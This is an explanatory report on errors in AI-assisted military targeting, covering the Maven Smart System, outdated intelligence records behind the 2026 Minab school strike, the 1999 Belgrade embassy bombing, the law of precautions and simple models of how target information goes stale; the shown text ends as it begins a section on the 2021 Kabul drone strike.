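# Missing Context, Real-Time Intelligence and Error Detection in AI Targeting Systems

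## How AI is used to choose military targets, and where errors enter

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack, check that they may attack it, and judge the result. Staff officers and intelligence analysts long did this work by hand, from photographs, intercepted messages and written reports. Over the past decade they have used machine learning for parts of it, which is software that learns patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. An AI targeting system is software that uses machine learning to detect, identify, propose or rank military targets, whether it advises people or controls a weapon. The United States and Israel use such systems. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a 2026 commentary from a British defence think tank, says China, Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom have also brought AI into targeting.

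AI appeals to militaries mainly because it speeds up the choice of targets, but the worry is that a mistake can pass through the process just as quickly. On the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, a US missile hit a school in Minab. RUSI attributes the strike to faulty historical data.

### Advice to people, and control of a weapon

Most publicly known AI targeting systems are decision-support systems, whose output goes to people who decide whether to strike. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision-support systems back to the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees. Today's versions learn from data.

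The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once someone activates it, can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. Some weapons are only partly autonomous. For example, a person may pick the target for a drone that then steers itself through the final stretch because it has lost its radio link. Wood and colleagues discuss this as "last mile targeting".

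A reviewer has a chance to catch a decision-support system's mistake before anyone fires. Most of that chance is gone once people launch an autonomous weapon, so the safeguards have to lie in its design, its testing, and the limits people set on where and when to launch it.

### From first detection to strike

Armies divide targeting into steps in different ways. The US Army's manual FM 3-60 uses a repeating cycle of deciding, detecting, delivering and assessing. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau, an Army information operations officer writing in a personal capacity, explains this cycle in Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026). Smaller steps make it easier to see where the software is used. Suppose a satellite photographs a walled compound at the edge of a town.

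The first step is finding objects that merit a closer look. Satellites and drones collect far more imagery than analysts can review, so an object-detection model scans it, draws a box around each object it recognises, and attaches a label ("truck") and a confidence score. People choose where the sensors point and which kinds of object matter.

When an image shows six trucks in a yard, analysts need other evidence to identify the compound, and software increasingly combines that evidence with the image. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a product of Palantir, the US data-analysis company that also develops the Pentagon's main targeting platform. In MetaConstellation, vision models track vehicles and buildings, language software searches text for hostile actors and their locations, and users write rules that trigger an alert. An analyst still has to judge whether the trucks, a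 radio intercept and an informant's old report concern the same place.

If the answer is yes, the compound gets a target record, a database entry listing what a site or person is, where it is, and the supporting evidence. Language models can condense the underlying reports into a draft or a short brief, but a single page has little room for the age and origin of each piece of evidence. The record may then go unused for years.

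Target vetting checks whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate. US joint doctrine separates it from validation, which checks whether the target serves the commander's aims and complies with the law. Staff also compare the target's location with the no-strike list of protected places, such as schools and hospitals. Software can search for conflicts between the target's record and other databases, but analysts have to resolve them.

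Lawyers then advise on whether the compound is a military objective and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military gain. RUSI lists estimating collateral damage, which means forecasting that harm, among the functions of AI. If the record lists the compound as a barracks, even a good model will estimate the harm from striking a barracks. RUSI's researchers argue that where forces automate these assessments, the senior people who carry the risk must understand how accurate the assessments are.

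A commander decides whether to approve the target. By this point, software may have ranked the compound against hundreds of other targets and matched it with an aircraft and a munition. The commander can refuse, but the ranking has already largely determined which targets the commander sees. In Global Security Review, Fecteau warns that people who formally make the final decision may come to validate the model's logic rather than challenge it. Psychologists call this general tendency automation bias.

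Minutes or hours pass between a strike's approval and its impact, and the last clear observation of a planned target may be even older. Only some weapons let a crew divert or abort the strike. Afterward, analysts and image-comparison software assess the damage, which can also reveal a mistake if someone checks who was in the building as well as whether it was destroyed.

### The Maven Smart System

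The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir develops for the US Department of Defense. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to help analysts who were searching drone footage frame by frame. Google, the first contractor, let the contract lapse after employees protested, as Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) recounts.

Maven now takes in data from more than 150 sources, according to Palantir's demonstrations. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* lists satellite imagery, drone video, radar, infrared sensors, intercepted signals and location data. Vision models trained on millions of labelled images put yellow boxes around possible targets. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, but they rely on lists, so a school missing from those lists gets no outline. Another tool proposes a platform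 and munition for each target.

The number of Maven Smart System users has grown fast. It passed 20,000 by May 2025, according to a Washington Post report cited in India TV's *How US military used AI to attack Iran and hit 1,000 targets*. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, put it at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 that September. Many of them do not choose targets. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has described uses in logistics, force readiness and budgeting, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*.

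The public figures on targeting come from officials and the vendor. Terrill reports in Military Times that, according to defense officials, US forces relied on Maven to find and strike over 2,000 separate targets in Iran in the war's first 96 hours. The same officials said the system read about 6 million pages of text a day. Stanley gave a figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Harper. These figures average roughly one target every three minutes in the first four days and one every four minutes over the longer period. Many teams worked in parallel, so the averages do not show how long anyone spent on a given target. The figures also count all targets struck, whether or not they were correctly identified.

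Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, told CBS in October 2026 that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours, or about 14 seconds per strike. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports the interview. Sankar sells the product, and his figures are for planning. If checking the evidence has not sped up as much, the people doing it will either delay strikes or check less.

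The little independent evidence on civilian harm so far does not support officials' claim that the speed of AI targeting leads to better decisions. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm rose when the US military introduced AI to its targeting in Somalia, and found no evidence that the technology reduced it. The timing is only weak evidence that AI caused the rise, but it does count against assuming that the software made strikes safer.

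Maven also contains large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots. For most of the Iran war, the main one was Claude, from the US company Anthropic. According to the BBC's sources in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, analysts gathered satellite imagery and drone footage in Maven and fed them to Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying potential targets. Officials often used the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors. The Washington Post's sources, cited by India TV, add that Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and helped assess strikes afterwards.

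The Pentagon says it no longer uses Claude. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026, after the company refused to drop limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Accounts differ on when the change reached Maven. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Under Secretary Emil Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". The BBC's sources said Claude was still in use around the end of September, including in operations against Iran. On 5 October the department told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, and *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* (MeriTalk) reports the same statement. According to Clubic, Sankar named the replacements as Nvidia's Nemotron and models from xAI, OpenAI and Google. Replacing the model matters for error because tests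 of one model are poor evidence about the mistakes another will make.

### Four kinds of error

Whether a strike on the compound would be right depends on context as well as the trucks in the picture. Context means the facts beyond the detected object that determine whether a strike is lawful and right, such as the site's current use, who is there and what they are doing. Real-time intelligence is observation recent enough to describe the target at the moment of the strike. How recent it must be depends on the target. A week-old photograph may be enough to locate a bridge, but a view of a moving car can be out of date in seconds.

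The compound can go wrong in four ways.

- **A stale record.** This is a target record that was once right and no longer matches the world. The army left the compound four years ago and a clinic moved in, but nobody changed the entry.
- **A scene that has changed.** The record is sound and the last look was recent. At noon the yard holds only military trucks; ten minutes later two buses of families fleeing shelling pull in.
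- **A wrong inference about a person or place.** The model labels every object correctly. There are trucks, men are loading crates, and one man's phone has been in touch with an army officer. The analyst concludes that this is a supply unit. It is a relief charity, and the officer is the driver's brother.
- **A misrecognised object.** The model labels a lorry carrying irrigation pipes as a rocket launcher.

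These errors need separate treatment because the same remedy does not work on all of them. A new photograph would show the buses if it arrived in time, and might reveal the clinic if the clinic has signs or an ambulance outside. It would not help with the charity, because the original picture was accurate. It might not help with the irrigation pipes either, because the same model could mislabel the new photograph in the same way.

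RUSI and Fecteau both treat outdated intelligence as a failure of people rather than of AI, which is a fair description of where the error starts. But software contributes to the error when it ranks an outdated record highly and presents it to a commander, even if every component works as designed.

A false positive is something that a system or an analyst wrongly marks as a military target. The clinic, the charity and the pipe lorry are all false positives. The buses are a harder case, because the depot is still a military target and the error is about who is there. A missed target is a real military target that nobody marks. If operators set a detector to flag weaker resemblances to a target, it will miss fewer targets but produce more false positives.

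When targets are rare, most of a detector's flags can be wrong even if it labels nearly every object correctly. For example, if 100 of 10,000 vehicles are rocket launchers, a detector might find 90 of them and wrongly flag 2 per cent of the other 9,900, which is 198 vehicles. It would label almost 98 per cent of the vehicles correctly, but more than two-thirds of its 288 flags would be wrong. Whether those errors lead to strikes depends on the steps between the flag and the strike.

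### The legal duty to verify

The law of war requires those steps. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the precautions. Under paragraph 2(a)(i), those who plan or decide upon an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that its objectives are military and are neither civilian nor under special protection. Under paragraph 2(b), the attacker must cancel or suspend the attack if it later "becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one", that it has special protection, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive.

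Article 52 of the same treaty defines a military objective partly by its use, and by the advantage its destruction offers "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A compound does not qualify just because it was a barracks four years ago. If there is doubt about whether a place that normally serves civilians, such as a school, is in military use, the attacker must presume that it is not.

When the United Kingdom ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, it understood "feasible" to mean what is practicable in the circumstances at the time, taking into account humanitarian and military considerations. The duty to take feasible precautions therefore requires a practicable effort, and a mistaken strike does not by itself prove a breach. The standard can also rise, because a check that once took an analyst a week is much harder to call infeasible if it now takes a minute.

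The Protocol binds the more than 170 states that have joined it, including the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Russia, Ukraine and China. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel, India, Pakistan and Turkey have not joined either. Article 57 therefore did not bind the United States, Israel or Iran as treaty law in the 2026 war. The International Committee of the Red Cross found in its 2005 study of customary law that the duties to verify and to cancel bind every state, regardless of ratification. The United States does not accept the study in full, but its Law of War Manual requires feasible precautions. Under a 2023 revision to the manual, forces must also presume that people and objects are civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise.

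The duty to cancel a strike can work only if someone is still watching the target. If a commander approves a strike on the compound at noon and no one receives a new picture before impact, the people who could cancel it won't know that the buses have arrived.

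## Outdated records and the strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. US military records still classified the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), Iran's most powerful armed force, although it had been a school for years.

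The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a US cruise missile that Iran does not possess, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Most public information about the causes comes from anonymous officials who spoke to Bloomberg, whose investigation appears in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The satellite images it describes are commercially available, but people outside the government cannot check the officials' statements about the Pentagon's internal inquiry.

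### How the school stayed on file as a naval base

Years earlier, US intelligence had correctly identified the compound as an IRGC base. Part of it later became a school, but sources disagree about when. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* puts the conversion more than a decade before the attack. A summary of New York Times reporting in ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) dates a dividing barrier and a separate school entrance to 2016. In commercial satellite images that Bloomberg analysed, the walls and entrances appear complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground.

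At least one US analyst noticed the changes and in 2019 logged remarks about them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which is used in targeting. A US official went further, telling the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school but that the finding was not shared widely enough among the military staffs and agencies. A note identifying a school should be enough to suspend the target, whereas a remark about new walls needs someone to follow it up.

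The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that reviewers examined the building several times but nobody updated the database.

NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report from June that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. But images that old would date from about 2019, after the walls and the playground had appeared in commercial pictures. The images may have been older than reported, or too coarse to show the markings. Or signs of a school may have been visible and nobody recognised them, in which case newer images might not have helped.

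### From the database to the strike

In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault. Planners wanted strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. The IRGC's naval division was high on the list at Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters that runs US operations in the Middle East. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. According to the New York Times account in ARY News, Centcom produced the strike coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA).

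US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials told Bloomberg that the order left less time to finalise targets. In earlier conflicts, staff needed hours to list proposed targets and assess how each fitted the operation's aims. With Maven, much of that work took several minutes. Preparing lists faster did not by itself speed up vetting, so more targets were waiting to be vetted at once.

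The attacker set the timetable that created the pressure. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel in the Pentagon's legal office, told Bloomberg that a rush to hit pre-planned targets differs from urgency in combat, especially in an operation launched by choice. The compound had been on file for years, so analysts could have checked it long before the order to strike.

Several later reviews could have caught the error. Target vetting is optional under US doctrine. The Decoder reports that Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but that it is unclear whether anyone started the formal vetting process. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign.

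In the Semafor report *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) writes that reviewers also normally check planned targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something looks odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. Military experts told Albergotti it was unclear whether anyone requested such a comparison for Minab. Someone who had only the outdated material would have had little reason to request one.

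The no-strike list was also outdated, which made it a weak safeguard. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that this problem was well known inside the department. His office had been updating the list until Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff. Partly because of those cuts, no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site.

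Saturday, 28 February, was a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., and when the news reached Minab, the teachers decided to send the children home and phoned their parents. At 10:15, state media announced that all schools were closing. One father collected his 10-year-old son, left two young relatives who were waiting for their own father, and drove to a supermarket. He heard the explosions ten minutes later.

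Munitions struck at least five buildings in the compound. Bloomberg reports that two Tomahawks hit the school and its grounds, while the Associated Press could not establish the number. United Nations investigators later concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. If they are right, the missiles worked as designed, and better guidance would not have prevented any of the deaths.

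### How many people died

Published death tolls vary widely, and the table below sets out the main counts. The first Iranian figures appear in Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026), and the local prosecutor's final count is in DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026). The UN mission's toll for Minab is the total of at least 178 deaths in two US strikes that day, given in Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, minus the 22 deaths in another town, Lamerd. The highest figure in the table comes from a letter by members of Congress, which the Office of Rep. Crow (2026) published.

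| Who counted | When | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors at the local hospital (Associated Press) | 28 February | at least 108 | not given |
| Iranian authorities (Amnesty International) | March | 168 | at least 110 |
| Minab's prosecutor (DeCamp) | early April | 156 | 120 |
| Airwars, from names (Associated Press) | mid-2026 | 157 to 168 | 123 |
| UN mission (Gulf News) | September | 156, by subtraction | not given |
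| Members of Congress (Office of Rep. Crow) | October | 175 | 120 |

The best-supported figure is 156 or 157 dead, of whom about 120 were children. Airwars spent months matching names to open sources and identified 157 people, and the prosecutor's final count is within one of that. The two counts are probably not fully independent, since Iran's government controlled most of the information leaving Minab. The prosecutor's total includes a teacher's unborn child.

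The "at least 110" children in the early Iranian statement looks like an understatement, because the 66 boys and 54 girls it listed add up to 120. Airwars's higher figure of 123 may reflect a different definition, since it counted everyone aged 13 or under and the prosecutor counted pupils. No source explains why the official total fell from 168 to 156. The number 168 is still used as a symbol, and Iran's footballers wore it on pins at the World Cup. Iranian officials sometimes give 168 as the number of children alone, which no count supports.

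### MIDB and its delayed successor

The database that still listed the school as a naval facility is part of the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), the DIA-run system that holds the US military's basic intelligence on foreign forces and installations. Each installation has an identifying number and a code for its function. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, The Decoder reports. An observation therefore affects targeting only if somebody with access updates the right record. Otherwise the old code remains, and any software that reads the database will treat it as current.

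At least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to the authoritative target database. Outdated records were a visible problem long before the Minab strike. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

The DIA is developing a replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), which is supposed to automate much of this work but is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of the US Congress, pointed to long-standing deficiencies. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws and the delay, a DIA spokesperson did not address them directly and referred to the thorough work of the agency's analysts.

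MARS might have helped at Minab if it had attached the 2019 remarks to the target record, because a reviewer could then have read them. But someone would still have had to decide what the new walls meant and correct the function code. A modern database also needs to record when someone last confirmed the site's use separately from when someone last edited the record. Otherwise, correcting a coordinate could make a ten-year-old classification look current.

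That work takes people as well as software. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and Project Maven's founding director, said targeting had become a dying career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. He also said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

### Human record-keeping or reliance on AI

There have been two competing explanations of the strike since March. Sources who spoke to Albergotti blame human analysts, who they say missed changes in satellite images and either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. The information was easy to find, since Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because software can compare far more images and documents than human analysts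 can.

A Palantir spokesperson said that the company was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed the software had failed. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data.

The officials who described the Pentagon's inquiry to Bloomberg accept that the intelligence was outdated, but they say another cause was that some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence behind a target. The officials did not know where that expectation came from. People familiar with the contracts said users of such tools commonly develop an understanding of them that differs from the contract.

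These accounts are compatible, because the first explains how the wrong entry got there and the second explains why fewer people questioned it. If users wrongly believe that the software checks the data, harm can result even when the software does everything its maker promised, because the users rely on the software to catch errors while the maker relies on the users.

The Bloomberg account may deserve more weight on this point because its sources took part in the inquiry and spoke about six months later than Albergotti's, who were former officers and people familiar with parts of the campaign. Still, both sets of sources are anonymous, and officials may have reasons to spread the blame. Albergotti's claim that AI would have caught the error is untested. The error got through while Maven was in use, but this is weak evidence of what software could do if someone gave it the task. Palantir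 has since added a function that reviews the underlying intelligence again.

It is also unclear how much Maven contributed to the choice of the school in particular. More than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth about this on 12 March, and the Pentagon declined to answer publicly, citing its investigation. A former CIA director has since said he believed a human made the decision with help from AI, according to NDTV's *Will Find You* (2026). His account fits both explanations, since a person can make the final decision after relying on a check that never took place. Maven's logs could help settle this if they show what users saw when they opened the Minab record, including the date of its imagery, and which reviews they skipped or completed.

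### The UN finding and the unpublished Pentagon report

The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a group of experts created by the UN Human Rights Council, reported in September 2026 that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both at Minab and at Lamerd. It said the US had not taken every feasible step to check whether the Minab building was a military target, a failure it described as going "beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *US strike on Minab school, anti-govt protest crackdown* reports that the mission also called the school "clearly identifiable".

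The mission's case therefore rests on a failure to check, and does not require that anyone in the US military knew the building was a school. The public evidence supports the claim that checking was feasible well, because commercial images and an internet search would both have raised doubts. Whether the strike was a war crime is more contested, since that depends on what the responsible people knew and disregarded, and the Pentagon still holds that evidence. The mission's standard of "reasonable grounds" is also lower than the one a criminal court would apply, and its report is not legally binding. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. Centcom denies responsibility for the Lamerd strike.

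The Pentagon's own investigation began in March, and by September officials were saying it had been all but complete for several months. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, published by The Straits Times, says sources told Bloomberg in October that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report back until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest. On 20 October, Hegseth said that the investigation was still under way and that the department would release it "when it's time" (transcribed in Rupar, 2026).

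The report did not come out promptly after the elections. The Pentagon had still not stated the causes of the strike by 22 November, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Atlantic. By comparison, after a US drone strike killed 10 civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

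The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of its completion, but the Pentagon decides when the investigation is complete. Giving the report to the committee also would not guarantee that the public will see it.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

Outdated databases led to a mistaken strike long before the military used machine learning for targeting. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, a US bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a few hundred metres away.

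George Tenet, then director of the CIA, explained the error to the House intelligence committee that July. CIA officers had a street address for the arms agency and estimated its position from the house numbers on parallel streets. This method was far too crude for aiming bombs, and it led them to the wrong building. Staff then searched military and intelligence databases for embassies and other protected places nearby. The embassy had moved in 1996, and American officials had visited it at its new location, but the search did not reveal the error because nobody had entered the new address in any of the databases.

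One intelligence officer suspected that the building was not the arms agency's headquarters and raised the question before the attack, but the strike went ahead, much as the 2019 remarks about Minab did not reach the people choosing targets. China never accepted that the bombing was an accident.

In Belgrade, the target's location was wrong from the start, and the databases meant to prevent a strike on the embassy were out of date. In Minab, the target record and the no-strike list were both out of date. Both cases show why a search that finds no conflict is weak evidence of safety, since a protected site may be there but not recorded.

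The Belgrade bombing also complicates the argument that speed caused the Minab strike. Tenet said the arms agency was the only target in the campaign that the CIA itself had nominated, so its officers were not working through a list of hundreds, and the reviewers still missed the error. Slowing down would give reviewers more time, but they would also need a source of information other than the outdated databases.

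### How quickly a target list goes out of date

Even if every record on a list was right when analysts wrote it, some will become wrong as sites change use. A simple model gives a sense of scale. Suppose a fraction L of sites changes use each year, at a constant rate. Over a very short time dt, a site that has not yet changed has a probability of 1 − L dt of staying as it is. Multiplying those probabilities over t years gives the chance that a record of age t is still right:

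P(still right) = exp(−Lt)

Take a rate of 1 per cent a year and records that are seven years old, like the imagery reported at Minab. Then P = exp(−0.07), or about 0.932, so about 68 of every 1,000 records are wrong. The 1 per cent is an assumption for illustration. Other rates give very different results:

| Share of sites changing use each year | Wrong per 1,000 after 1 year | After 7 years | After 20 years |
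|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 7 | 20 |
| 1% | 10 | 68 | 181 |
| 3% | 30 | 189 | 451 |

The formula also gives the age at which someone should recheck a record. At 1 per cent a year, keeping the chance of error below 10 in 1,000 means confirming each record about once a year, and keeping it below 1 in 1,000 means confirming it about every five weeks. Checking many thousands of sites that often is a lot of work for analysts who have to look at each picture themselves, which is a good reason to use software to find the sites that have changed.

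The 68 errors would not all lead to strikes on civilians. An old barracks may now be empty, or it may be a military warehouse, which could still be a lawful target. Reviewers will also catch some of the errors. But many sites may change use at once. Armies often give up bases in groups, and a war can empty barracks and fill schools with displaced families within days, so assuming a constant rate would underestimate the errors when forces use the list most. Rates also differ by type of site, since a runway is harder to convert than an office.

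To measure L, a military would draw a random sample of records, with enough of each type and age. Analysts who could not see the existing classifications would establish each site's present use from new imagery and local sources. Older images could help date the changes. The rate is the number of sites that changed use divided by the total years covered for all sampled sites, counting each site only until its first change. For example, 20 changes in 2,000 site-years would give a rate of 1 per cent a year.

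The sample would have to be large. If 1,000 seven-year-old records contained 68 errors, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.8 to 1.3 per cent a year. Satellite pictures alone would also tend to underestimate the rate, because a building can change use without changing its appearance. The Minab school had a soccer pitch and painted walls, which made it easier to spot than a clinic in a former office would be.

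## What live surveillance adds and what it misses

An analyst can confirm in the morning that a building is a barracks and still not know who will be in it that afternoon. Families may arrive to shelter, or the officer being targeted may drive away. Soldiers may also surrender, and Additional Protocol I forbids attacking people who have clearly expressed an intention to do so. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, argues that autonomous weapons cannot recognise surrender. Even a weapon that could would miss a white flag raised after the last image was taken, as would a person relying on that image.

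### From the last look to the impact

Suppose the army still uses the compound at the edge of town, and a drone photographs it at noon. The picture takes two minutes to reach a headquarters, where a detection model and then an analyst spend three minutes on it. Legal advice and the commander's approval take 15 minutes. The aircraft needs five more to get into position, and the weapon flies for another five. When the weapon lands at 12:30, the picture behind the decision is 30 minutes old and does not show the two buses of families that arrived at 12:10.

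Live video can reach a crew within seconds, while a planned target may go days without a new picture, though these times are only illustrative.

AI mostly shortens processing and approval, which can make a strike safer. If approval took one minute instead of 15, the picture would be 16 minutes old at impact. But someone could have used those 14 minutes to look again or object. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. Whether faster approval makes strikes safer depends a lot on how a force uses the time it saves. It can take a second look just before launch, or it can attack more targets, which leaves the same cameras with more places to cover.

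Until launch, anyone with the authority can stop a strike, as long as new information reaches them. After launch, whether it can be stopped depends on the weapon. A crew guiding a missile with a laser can usually steer it away from the target. Newer Tomahawk cruise missiles can take new instructions by satellite, which matters because a Tomahawk takes more than an hour to fly 1,000 kilometres. Many bombs that rely on satellite navigation have no radio link, so nobody can divert them after release.

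Even with live video and a weapon it can divert, a crew cannot respond in time to changes in the last seconds before impact. Suppose the video arrives two seconds late, someone takes ten seconds to notice a person entering the target area and call out, the crew takes three seconds to react, and the weapon cannot turn away in its last five seconds. The crew then cannot divert the weapon in time to spare anyone who enters during the final 20 seconds.

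### How quickly an empty building fills

Suppose people reach an empty building at an average rate of r an hour, independently of one another. The formula for ageing target records applies here too: the chance that nobody comes within t hours is exp(−rt), which gives:

P(someone has arrived) = 1 − exp(−rt)

With two arrivals an hour and a gap of half an hour, rt is 1 and the chance is 63 per cent. Other gaps give:

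| Time since the last look | Chance that someone has arrived |
|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1% |
| 5 minutes | 15% |
| 10 minutes | 28% |
| 30 minutes | 63% |
| 1 hour | 86% |

On these assumptions, live video and a weapon that the crew can divert would cut the risk from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent. Looking harder before launch can't achieve that, because keeping the risk below 1 per cent means looking within about 18 seconds of impact. If the weapon flies for five minutes, someone has to keep watching after launch.

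But people don't usually arrive one at a time at a steady rate. If they still averaged two an hour but came in groups of four, the chance of an arrival within half an hour would fall to 22 per cent, though each arrival would put four people at risk. Rates also jump when a shift ends or shelling starts nearby, and an average from a quiet week would then be far too low.

### Age of information and age of incorrect information

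Engineers who study remote sensors have two measures of how out of date an observer is. The age of information is the present time minus the time stamp of the newest observation received. If t is the present time and U(t) is that time stamp:

Age of information = t − U(t)

Maatouk, Kriouile and colleagues (2019), in *The Age of Incorrect Information*, objected that this number keeps rising even while the observer's belief is correct. Their alternative, the age of incorrect information, counts only the time during which the estimate is wrong. If V(t) is the last time the estimate was right:

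Age of incorrect information = t − V(t) while the estimate is wrong, and 0 while it is right

At the compound, the estimate is that the yard holds no civilians. Suppose the strike does not happen and the buses leave at 12:40:

| Time | In the yard | Age of information | Age of incorrect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:05 | Trucks | 5 minutes | 0 |
| 12:20 | Trucks and buses | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
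| 12:30 | Trucks and buses | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 12:45 | Trucks | 45 minutes | 0 |

In the last row, the second measure has returned to zero without a new picture because the yard has gone back to the state the observer still believes it is in. Zanni, Assaad and Soleymani (2026) note this difference between the two measures in *Age of Incorrect Information for Pull-Based State Estimation of General Markov Sources*.

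The age of incorrect information fits targeting better because an old picture does no harm while it is still accurate, but a one-minute-old picture of a yard is dangerous if a bus has just arrived. The harm can also grow the longer the error lasts. If people keep arriving at two an hour and nobody leaves, the expected number of unseen people is one, plus two for every hour since the first arrival. In a single strike, however, someone who walked in a minute ago is in as much danger as someone who came an hour ago. The measure is therefore more useful for judging surveillance across many targets than for deciding one attack, where what matters is whether the belief will be wrong at impact.

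Measuring the age of information takes only a clock and a reliable time stamp, but measuring the age of incorrect information requires the target's true state, which the observer doesn't know. Zanni and colleagues distinguish systems in which the sensor sees the source and decides when to send an update from systems in which the observer must request one. Targeting is mostly the second kind, since an air force usually has to look to find out that a family has moved into an old barracks. Cosandal, Ulukus and Akar (2026) studied the effect of delay in *Minimizing Age of Incorrect Information in Pull-Based Remote Estimation*. With a delay of even one time step, the observer doesn't know for certain what state the source is in or how long the estimate has been wrong.

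An observer can still calculate the expected age of incorrect information. Zanni and colleagues proved that, in their model, everything the observer can infer depends on the last state seen and the time since then. If the system still lists the building as empty, the expected age is t − (1 − exp(−rt))/r, where t is the time since the last observation and r is the arrival rate. After 30 minutes at two arrivals an hour, that is about 11 minutes.

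Both 2026 papers use an estimator that picks the most likely present state instead of repeating the last observation. For the building, the estimator would switch from "empty" to "occupied" after about 21 minutes without a new picture, because by then someone has more likely arrived than not. A military would need to stop trusting "empty" far sooner.

This work suggests that a commander's screen should show what a sensor last recorded at each site and when. As with target records, the time shown should be that of the observation, not of the latest update. The display could also fade or withdraw the claim "no civilians seen" as the observation ages, faster for a bus station than for a remote depot. However, both papers assume the observer knows how the source tends to change, and in a war, nobody may know how often people enter a given building.

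### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

Live video does not help if people misread it. On 29 August 2021, during the last days of the US evacuation from Afghanistan, an American drone fired a Hellfire missile at a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul and killed 10 civilians, seven of them children. Officials attributed the mistake to how people interpreted video and intelligence. They did not blame AI, but software that labels video would have worked from the same footage.

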